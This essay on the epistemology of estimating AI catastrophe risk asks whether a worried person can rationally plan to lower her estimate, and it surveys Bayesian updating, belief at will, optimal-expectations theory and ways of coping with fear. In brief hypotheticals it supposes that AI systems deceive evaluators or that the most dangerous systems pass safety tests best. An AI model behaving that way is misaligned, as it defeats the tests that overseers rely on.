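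Ruth could do the same if a friend had seen the spring safety report before publication. The friend would paint the wall if the report was reassuring and use the light if it was alarming. On the externalist view, Ruth would learn from the painted wall that the report was reassuring, and her estimate would fall to 12.5%. She would learn nothing new from the lit wall and would stay at 20%. Her expected estimate would be 15.2%, with no risk of a rise.

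The scheme is absurd, since Ruth knows beforehand that she will see a red-looking wall either way. Salow concludes that the externalists are wrong and that a person's evidence always determines what evidence they have. Salow also proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, intentionally biased inquiry is possible only if this principle fails. Dorst accepts the connection but draws the opposite conclusion, using an example with the same structure as the wall case to show that a rational person might value such a change. Salow acknowledges that rejecting externalism makes it hard to explain how anyone can know that a wall is red rather than merely red-looking.

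In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) keeps externalism but gives up conditionalizing, and uses a game with three cups to show why. Suppose a friend of Ruth's knows whether a catastrophe is coming. If it isn't, the friend hides a ball under the middle cup. If it is, the friend tosses a coin to decide which outer cup to hide the ball under. The friend then lifts an outer cup that they know is empty.

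If Ruth learns only that the ball isn't under the cup the friend lifts, conditionalizing rules out half of the catastrophic futures and none of the safe ones. Her estimate falls from 20% to 11.1%, whichever cup it is. Two more rounds lower it to 5.9% and then 3%. Gallow calls this "self-delusion, no more".

An ordinary player avoids the mistake by also considering which cup the friend chose to lift. The friend is certain to lift the left cup if the ball is under the right one, but only 50% likely to if the ball is under the middle one. This exactly cancels the fall, so Ruth stays at 20%. The problem arises only for someone who can't be sure what they have learned.

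Gallow's alternative rule is for people who know that they may misread their evidence. After responding as though experience had shown E, their credence in H should be

P_E(H) = Σ_F P(H | experience shows F) × P(experience shows F | I respond as if it showed E).

The symbol Σ_F means summing over every F that experience might show. The person works out what their credence should be given each F they might really have seen, then averages these credences, weighting each by how likely that F is, given how they responded.

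Suppose Ruth never mistakes a reassuring report for an alarming one, but has a 10% chance of mistaking an alarming report for a reassuring one. She will then take the report to be reassuring 67.6% of the time, and she will be right in about 95% of those cases. Under Gallow's rule, her estimate then falls to 13.6% instead of 12.5%. When she takes the report to be alarming, her estimate rises to 33.3% as before, so her expected estimate is 20%. If she ignored her tendency to misread, it would be 19.25%. In the wall example, where she would respond to the paint and the light in the same way, the rule leaves her estimate at 20%.

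Gallow proves that the rule always conserves expected evidence. It also makes a person as accurate as they can expect to be, given their chances of error. *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022) reaches a similar result for someone waiting in a café who thinks the next person through the door is equally likely to be an old friend or a lookalike. This person always recognises the friend, but half the time they also "recognise" the lookalike. If they plan to be certain when they see the friend and to stay at 50% when they see the lookalike, they will on average be 87.5% confident that it's the friend. Their expected squared error will be 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would get by not looking. The best plan is to be two thirds confident when they seem to recognise the friend and to drop to zero otherwise. They will seem to recognise the friend three quarters of the time, so their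 average credence stays at 50%.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Salow's proof assumes that nobody discovers a new possibility during the inquiry. The theorem assumes this too, because it averages over outcomes a person has already considered. If Ruth has never thought of an outcome, she has no credence in it and no conditional credence to adopt when she hears of it.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe two ways a person's awareness can grow. In their example, someone deciding whether to see a foreign film expects it to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. They may realise that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, which divides the possibilities they already had. Or they may realise that the film could be a drama, which adds a new one.

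One proposed rule for such cases is Reverse Bayesianism, introduced by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. It keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. Suppose Ruth gives 20% to catastrophe, 30% to survival because of strict international limits on AI, and 50% to survival without them. She then hears of a way to make AI safe that she had never considered, and gives it 20%. Under the rule, the old possibilities are scaled down to fit the remaining 80%, so catastrophe falls to 16%. If she instead hears of a new way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and gives that 20%, her total for catastrophe rises to 36%.

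Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't always require this rule, because a new idea can change how the old possibilities relate to one another. Ruth might take an AI system's strange test answers as a sign of deception until someone points out that a faulty test could produce them. Catastrophe would then become less likely relative to her other old possibilities. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos also thinks that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer here, and proposes that people first revise their set of possibilities and then extend their credences to the new ones.

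Ruth can reasonably expect to hear ideas about AI in 2027 that she can't imagine now, but they could be alarming as well as comforting, so this gap in the theory may not leave room for her plan. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that eats an invasive cactus. The conservationist has considered that the moth might not eat the cactus, but has overlooked the danger that it might become a pest itself and the possibility that a different method of control might be safer.

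Even if Ruth can't say what the new ideas will be, she can think about how they might change her estimate. Suppose she sees a 30% chance of hearing a major new idea in 2027, which would be equally likely to justify an estimate of 10% or of 40%. If she would otherwise stay at 20%, her expected estimate is 21.5%. For her expected estimate to be 20%, comforting ideas would have to be twice as likely as alarming ones. If she has good reason to think they are more than twice as likely, she can lower her estimate now, but not knowing what the ideas are doesn't give her such a reason.

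In a talk at the *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*, Stefánsson drew the same distinction between having a new idea and expecting one. He said that rationality places hardly any general constraints on how people respond to a new possibility, but "surprisingly strict" ones on how they can expect themselves to respond. *Beyond Uncertainty* uses a version of the Dutch book argument to defend a principle of this kind, Awareness Reflection.

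### Estimates given as a range

Many people would rather say "somewhere between 5% and 40%" than give a single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and often represent it with a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability. The person conditionalizes every function in the set on new evidence. The resulting range can be wider than before, and they can sometimes predict this.

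Suppose Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly 20% but doesn't know how to interpret a new safety test. On one view, dangerous systems are more likely to fail it, so a reassuring result has a 40% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 70% chance if it isn't. On another view, the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, so the two figures should be swapped. Ruth can't say how likely each view is, and she keeps both.

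| | Ruth's estimate if dangerous systems tend to fail | Ruth's estimate if dangerous systems tend to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a reassuring result | 12.5% | 30.4% |
| After an alarming result | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Whatever the result, Ruth's single figure will become a range, either 12.5% to 30.4% or 11.1% to 33.3%, which is called dilation. She knows before the test that the bottom of the range will be below 20% and the top above it. Within each column, the average estimate after the test is still 20%, so she has no reason to expect a fall on either view. She could produce a lower figure only by quoting the bottom of the range and leaving out the top.

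Dilation is a strange response to evidence, because learning something leaves Ruth less able to give an answer. It can also make learning look harmful. Suppose she is cautious and values every bet by the worst figure in her range. Before the test, a ticket that pays $100 if there is no catastrophe is worth $80 to her. Afterwards it is worth about $70 or $67, so she can predict that either result will make her willing to sell it for less. Dorst points out that under many models of imprecise credence, a person can expect free information to lead to worse decisions. If Ruth's fear also follows the highest probability of catastrophe in her range, either result will make her feel worse.

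A wide range doesn't give her evidence for its lowest figure. If she honestly can't say more than "between 5% and 40%", she already considers 5% reasonable, but picking it because she can live with it would be a practical choice. She would be discarding every higher figure without having learned anything against them, and someone who wanted to raise the alarm could adopt 40% in the same way.

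## Practical reasons for a lower estimate, and calm without one

Ruth could admit that she would be choosing 5% for practical reasons and ask what is wrong with that. She takes a painkiller for toothache without needing evidence that the tooth is healthy. If she lies awake believing the risk is 20% and could sleep believing it is 5%, perhaps the sleep is reason enough to hold the lower estimate, even if it is less accurate.

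### Whether comfort can justify a belief

Evidentialists think that only evidence can make a belief rational. On their view, if Ruth's evidence supports an estimate of 20%, she should hold that estimate even if it makes her sleep badly.

Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, argues that evidentialists treat belief as a special case without good reason. Suppose someone learns that time in nature, music and belief in an afterlife all go with happiness, and is given a machine with three buttons. One takes them to a rainforest in Costa Rica, one plays a favourite CD, and one instantly makes them believe in an afterlife, although their evidence is strongly against it. Rinard thinks that if happiness makes it rational to be in the rainforest or listen to the CD, it can make the belief rational too. Rinard calls this principle Equal Treatment, meaning that the same kinds of considerations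 determine whether it is rational to hold a belief as determine whether it is rational to wear a raincoat.

Evidence still matters under Equal Treatment, because people usually do better with true beliefs. Rinard compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in tune. Singing in tune is normally the right policy, but not if a tyrant threatens to torture the singer for it. Equal Treatment doesn't support wishful thinking. Rinard would like it to be true that people sprout wings when they jump off a roof, but believing it would be very bad.

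Rinard also accepts that it could be rational to believe a contradiction if a trustworthy and powerful being promised everyone a life of bliss in return. So if the benefit were large enough, Equal Treatment could give Ruth a practical reason to violate conservation of expected evidence. The theorem would still be true, so she would be incoherent if she did.

*The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (Kelly 2002) defends the evidentialist side. Kelly agrees that a belief's benefits can justify doing things to acquire it, but denies that they can justify the belief itself. A belief is rational because of the considerations it is based on, and Kelly thinks a belief can't be based on its own benefits.

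Kelly tests what a belief is based on by asking what would make the person give it up. Suppose an agnostic decides that she would be better off believing in God, and immerses herself in religious life to bring this about. If a despot begins persecuting believers before she has come to believe, she abandons the project. If the persecution begins afterwards, she goes on believing, though she may wish she didn't. The benefits were her reason for the project, but her belief isn't based on them.

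Rinard replies that some people seem to base beliefs on benefits. Some theists say they believe because believing gives their lives meaning. As a child, the philosopher Roger White chose to believe there were no monsters under the bed, because it would make life easier. These cases show that people sometimes cite benefits as their reasons, but they don't clearly show that the benefits sustain the beliefs. A child who has survived many nights without meeting a monster also has good evidence that there are none.

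Kelly's test poses a problem for Ruth if she lowers her estimate to 5% to sleep better and then gets a job in which she would be happier at 20%. If she moves back to 20% to suit the job, her friends can learn about her circumstances from her estimate, but nothing about AI. If she stays at 5%, she must have a reason other than the benefit, and she still has to say what it is.

Some philosophers try to settle the dispute by distinguishing practical from evidential rationality, so that 5% could be practically rational for Ruth but evidentially irrational. Rinard objects that this leaves people without guidance, because nobody can both hold a belief and not hold it. That is a real drawback, but the distinction describes Ruth's position accurately. Even if Rinard is right that Ruth may hold 5% for the sake of sleep, Ruth still can't tell her friend that it is the better estimate.

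Kelly holds that a belief's costs, like its benefits, have no bearing on whether it is justified. Kelly therefore rejects the argument that credences are irrational because they would lose a person money. On this view, the $15 Ruth would lose on her ticket doesn't explain what is wrong with her plan.

People can also seek comfort without believing anything against the evidence. A nervous parent who can't sleep phones to find out whether their child has arrived safely. They call because they want to believe the child is safe, but they will believe it only if it seems true. It would be strange to instead take a pill that produced the belief and had no effect on the child's safety. Ruth's anxiety tablet would be such a pill, whereas reading the spring safety report is more like making the call.

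Kelly suggests that a perfectly rational person could go further and investigate only the questions on which their present evidence is unwelcome. They could then expect to end up with more welcome beliefs. This is compatible with conservation of expected evidence, which fixes the average credence, not the number of comfortable conclusions. Ruth's plan to stop reading reports as soon as she fell below 15% worked the same way.

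### Deciding to believe 5%

Ruth might instead just decide that the probability is 5%. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something at will. *Believing at Will* (Hieronymi, 2009) sets out his argument. To believe something is to take it to be true. If people could acquire beliefs at will, they could acquire them whether or not the beliefs were true. But nobody can, in full awareness, believe something while knowing that they adopted the belief regardless of its truth. So they could never know that they had acquired a particular belief at will. Williams thought that anyone who had this ability would have to know they had it, and concluded that nobody has it.

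The first part of the argument fits Ruth well. If she declares that the probability is 5% and then asks herself why, her answer is that she decided to, which isn't a fact about AI. She still remembers the evidence that led her to 20%, so she will find it hard to believe 5% even if she keeps saying it.

Jonathan Bennett showed that the argument doesn't rule out the ability altogether. He imagined a community called Credam, whose members can will themselves to believe something and then immediately forget having done so. They can do this only with claims they already thought had some evidence in their favour. If someone later tells them what they did, they either reject the story or lose the belief. They know they sometimes do this, but they never know which of their present beliefs they acquired this way.

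That knowledge would spoil some of the comfort. Suppose Ruth lived in Credam and noticed in December 2027 that her estimate was 5%. If she thought it equally likely that evidence had led her to 5% or that she had willed her estimate down from 20%, it should be 12.5%, halfway between 5% and 20%. To stay at 5%, she would have to forget that she had willed it down and also not suspect it.

Hieronymi accepts that Credam is possible but thinks its members make themselves believe things, as someone might by taking a pill, only faster, and that this isn't believing at will. Hieronymi argues that believing isn't itself an action, because someone who believes a claim is committed to its truth, and an action involves a different kind of commitment. Rinard sees no reason why a creature couldn't will itself to believe something and afterwards admit that its method had nothing to do with the truth. But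 Rinard allows that this may be difficult for human beings, so Ruth would probably need an indirect method. If she remembered using it, she would know that her new estimate was too low.

### When a small distortion pays

People might be better off if their minds distorted their beliefs without their noticing. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) develops the economic theory that Oster and colleagues used to explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid testing. In this theory, people enjoy looking forward to good things, and the best beliefs balance that pleasure against the harm from bad decisions.

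A simple version fits Ruth's case. Let p be the estimate her evidence supports and q the one she holds. Her distress is a × q, and the cost of the bad decisions she makes because of her error is b × (q − p)². Her total cost is

C(q) = aq + b(q − p)².

The slope of this curve is a + 2b(q − p). It is zero, and the total cost lowest, when

q = p − a/(2b).

If p is 0.20, a is 1 and b is 10, the best estimate for her to hold is 0.15.

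| Estimate Ruth holds | Distress | Cost of bad decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 19% | 0.190 | 0.001 | 0.191 |
| 15% | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.225 | 0.275 |

Lowering her estimate by the first percentage point reduces Ruth's distress by 0.010 and adds only 0.001 in harm from bad decisions. Lowering it by d reduces distress by a × d and adds b × d² in harm. For any positive a and b, the reduction in distress is larger when d is small enough, because d² shrinks faster than d. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern for investors. Even slight optimism makes the wait for returns more pleasant, and the slightly wrong portfolio it leads to does almost as well as the best one.

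With these numbers, 5% is worse for Ruth than 20%. An estimate of 5% would be best only if b were about 3.3, so that mistakes did her a third as much harm. If b were 2.5 or less, she would do best to believe there was no danger. The working paper *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes a similar extreme, in which someone has to make a burdensome effort to correct a problem. If nothing restrains their optimism, they believe luck will solve it completely, and they do nothing.

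The case for a small distortion depends on how Ruth's distress changes with her estimate. If she sleeps equally badly at every estimate above 15%, she gains nothing from lowering hers by the first few points. She might also care about the truth for its own sake. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes truth as a sacred value, preferable to any comforting falsehood. If each point of self-deception bothered Ruth at least as much as a point of danger does, even the smallest distortion would leave her worse off.

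The calculation also counts only the harm to Ruth herself. If she advised a government on AI, her mistakes would harm other people too, so b should be far larger. If b were 100, the best estimate would be 19.5%. Most people have so little influence over AI that b may be very small for each of them, which would favour a large distortion. But if everyone reasoned this way, a society could badly underestimate a danger it might have prevented. *A Slow Guide* says this is roughly what is happening, and blames the danger on too many people believing whatever is pleasant and convenient.

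Another of Brunnermeier and Parker's assumptions matters more for someone making a deliberate plan. They treat the distortion as "hard-wired and subconscious", and the people in their theory don't know about it and can't work out the true probabilities. Ruth does know, because she has to use 20% as the true figure to calculate that 15% is the best estimate to hold. She can go back to 20% whenever she has a decision to make, but when she lies awake she will also remember that she lowered her estimate.

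If she managed to forget the subtraction, she might repeat it. Starting from 15%, the formula gives 10%, then 5%, then zero. After two rounds, her total loss would be back to 0.200, and after four it would be 0.400, twice what it was when she was honest. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this by assuming that distorted probabilities are set once and never change.

That assumption also means that their optimists obey conservation of expected evidence. Someone who starts at 15% and reads the spring safety report will move to 9.2% if it is reassuring and to 26.1% if it is alarming. Weighted by how likely that person thinks each result is, the two estimates average 15%. The theory therefore describes a person who has always been too hopeful and responds correctly to news, not someone who is at 20% and plans to be lower next year.

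Ruth also can't count on her mind to choose the right amount of optimism. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people restrain their optimism when mistakes would hurt them more. But in experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, larger prizes for accuracy didn't reduce optimism overall.

The most comfortable belief can also be a pessimistic one. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, an asset has a 75% chance of doing well. About 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Neither group believes the true figure, and both are equally well off by the theory's measure. In *A Slow Guide*, the writer feels a similar pull towards a *higher* estimate of catastrophe, because certainty can be easier to bear than doubt and bad news hurts less when there is little hope left. If comfort could justify Ruth's 5%, it could also justify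 95% for someone with the same evidence and a different temperament.

### Beliefs that affect the outcome

Believing that something good will happen sometimes makes it more likely. Rinard's examples are a patient who is more likely to survive a dangerous illness if she believes she will, and an athlete who performs better when she is confident of winning.

Suppose the athlete has a 40% chance of winning if her credence in winning is below 50% on the day, and a 60% chance otherwise. A credence of either 40% or 60% would be correct if she held it, so she would have no reason to change it. Both have the same expected squared error, so she can aim for 60% because she wants to win, without losing accuracy. A credence of 90% would be overconfident, since her chance of winning would still be only 60%.

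Confidence can affect the outcome and still leave only one stable credence. Suppose the athlete's chance of winning is 30% plus four tenths of her credence that she will win. At a credence of 90%, her chance is 66%, so she should lower her credence; at 10%, her chance is 34%, so she should raise it. The only stable credence is 50%, which gives her a 50% chance of winning.

Conservation of expected evidence also applies to self-fulfilling beliefs. The first athlete should already put her chance of winning at 60% if she is certain that she will be confident on the day, and at 50% if she thinks she has an even chance of becoming confident.

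For Ruth's 5% estimate of AI catastrophe to be accurate because she believed it, her belief would have to lower the probability from 20% to 5%. If being calmer made her better at safety research, and her work reduced the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, the right estimate would fall from 20% to 19.9999%.

The beliefs of governments and AI companies matter much more, but their optimism could increase the danger. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 30% minus half of the estimate they share, because they take more care when they are worried. A shared estimate of 20% would then be accurate. If they all adopted Ruth's 5%, they would take fewer precautions and the probability would rise to 27.5%. Pessimism could also be harmful if it made people give up on precautions that would have worked.

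*A Slow Guide* recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Someone like this could choose a smaller goal with better odds, such as completing one useful piece of research, instead of lowering their estimate of catastrophe. Ruth's confidence that she can finish a course or get through a difficult month may affect whether she does, so she may have some room there to choose a hopeful belief that is also accurate.

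### Less fear at the same estimate

Ruth wants her estimate to be 5% only because she thinks she could live with that. If she could live with 20%, she would not need to change it.

Kelly separates judging a danger from fearing it with the example of a wild beast that has killed people and is more likely to attack if it senses fear. Someone facing the beast has good reason to be afraid but would be safer if they weren't. In Kelly's view, the advantage of being calm doesn't make the fear unreasonable, just as the benefits of a belief don't make it rational. But it does give the person a good reason to calm themselves if they can, which doesn't require deciding that the beast is harmless.

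People disagree about how much fear a high estimate calls for. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2023) collects advice from both sides. TurnTrout, who writes about AI alignment, accepts that the expected future is horrible but asks what theorem requires anyone to be glum about it. Yudkowsky considers sadness rational and refuses to escape it through "fake consolations". Ruth can agree with both, because grief can be an appropriate response to a 20% chance of catastrophe without lasting all day.

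Fear, unlike a probability estimate, has no obvious standard of accuracy. One of the posts that Scammell and DivineMango collect puts the chance of dying of cancer at about 14%, and most people live with that risk without thinking about it every day. An AI catastrophe would be worse, since it could also kill everyone they love. Still, the comparison suggests that probability alone doesn't determine how frightened people are.

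Spending less time thinking about AI catastrophe can greatly reduce distress. Suppose Ruth thinks about it for four hours a day, and her distress is proportional to her estimate multiplied by those hours. If she cuts this to one hour, her distress falls by three quarters while her estimate stays at 20%. Her expected distress after the spring report also falls by three quarters. Conservation of expected evidence applies to her credences and doesn't limit how much calmer she can expect to be.

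This weakens the practical case for 5%, even under Equal Treatment. In the simple version of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, thinking about the danger for a quarter of the time reduces a from 1 to 0.25. Ruth's total loss at an honest 20% is then 0.05, compared with the 0.175 she could reach by distorting her estimate alone. If she can become calmer in this way, distorting her estimate as well would save her less than 0.002.

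Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, discussed anxiety about extinction on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez, 2026). He described an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy in which anxious people weigh the evidence for and against a worry. It often helps someone who fears, because of an unanswered text, that a friend has stopped liking them. Greenberg thinks it is unhelpful for people who have already studied the risk of extinction carefully and concluded that it is serious. Ruth has checked her reasoning, so if she goes through it again at two in the morning, she will probably lose sleep and learn nothing new.

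Greenberg describes fear as preparation for short bursts of drastic action, and considers it a bad state to spend years in. Even an athlete who cares only about winning at the Olympics doesn't train at the limit all the time. Greenberg asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled her fear. She had felt that strong fear was the correct response to the facts, but she realised she would turn the dial much nearer to zero, though not all the way. Ruth could ask herself the same question without deciding anything about AI.

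She could also check the news less often. Suppose her estimate moves up or down by one point about three times a week, as in Kwa's example, and each point up hurts her twice as much as each point down comforts her. If she checks after every change, she expects 1.5 units of net distress a week. If she checks once a week, some of the changes cancel out before she sees them, and she expects only 0.75. Either way, she ends the week with the same evidence and the same estimate. This works only if she reads both the good and the bad news when she checks, and if nothing in it required her to act sooner.

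According to Greenberg, many people who scroll through alarming news are trying to rest, but end up more tense. He suggests replacing the scrolling with something that meets the same need, such as a walk or a call with a friend. Replacing it with work often fails, because the person still needs to rest.

Ruth can change how she responds when frightening thoughts do come, without having to think the danger is any smaller. Gretta Duleba was a therapist before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. In the speech *For every ailment under the sun*, Duleba describes imagining that her three children's lives might be cut short. The pain is so sharp that she can barely breathe, but it peaks and then recedes, and she notices that she and her children are alive now. She advises people to grieve for a while, turn to other things and come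 back to the grief later.

*A Slow Guide* objects that someone who believes in the danger but never thinks about it may be no better off than if they didn't believe in it. The post accepts changing one's feelings by making one's beliefs more accurate or by improving the world, but warns against shifting attention in ways that make one worse at dealing with the problem. On this view, gratitude journaling is probably fine because it brings good things to mind alongside the bad, while drugs and addictive video games mostly push the bad out of mind.

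The objection is sound if Ruth stops using her estimate altogether. If she ignores the danger when she chooses a job, votes or decides whether to have a child, her 20% has become little more than something she says. But a belief can affect what a person does without being constantly in mind. Someone can go weeks without thinking about house fires and still have insurance and a working smoke alarm. Ruth could set aside an hour a week for AI news and use her 20% in any decision that depends on it.

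For some purposes, Ruth could also suppose that there will be no catastrophe. Kelly thinks supposing, unlike believing, can be rational because of its benefits. In Kelly's example, people preparing for the future suppose that an unlikely disaster will happen, because only advance preparation could save them. Similarly, but more hopefully, Rodriguez acts as if she is in one of the futures where her work can make a difference, since in the others it can't. Ruth could plan a holiday for 2038 on the supposition that she will be there to take it, and still give 20% as her estimate if her friend asks.

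A commenter on *A Slow Guide* suggests a different use of supposition, in which someone who can't stop thinking about doom spends one to five minutes privately entertaining the thought that they were mistaken and the probability is close to zero. The commenter bases this on exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which people face what frightens them without performing their usual rituals. Ruth could try it and return to 20% when the time was up. If she lowered her estimate without a new reason, she would have let the exercise change her belief.

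### Evidence that calm is possible

The evidence that these methods work for fear of AI is thin. The advice in *A Slow Guide* and in Duleba's speech comes largely from personal experience, and what helped the writers may not help Ruth. Greenberg's team surveyed about 80 people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and found that distress was widespread. Some respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. Others may have found it easier to start because they were already less anxious, and this kind of survey can't distinguish the two explanations. The commenter calls exposure and response prevention the "gold standard" for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but its success there wouldn't show that it helps people whose fear rests on a considered estimate.

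To find out what works for her, Ruth could record each week how many nights she slept well, how many hours she spent thinking about AI, her estimate, and any new evidence that changed it. If she sleeps better and her estimate is still 20%, she has the relief she wanted. If her estimate falls as she relaxes, she should check whether fear had been inflating it or comfort is now lowering it.
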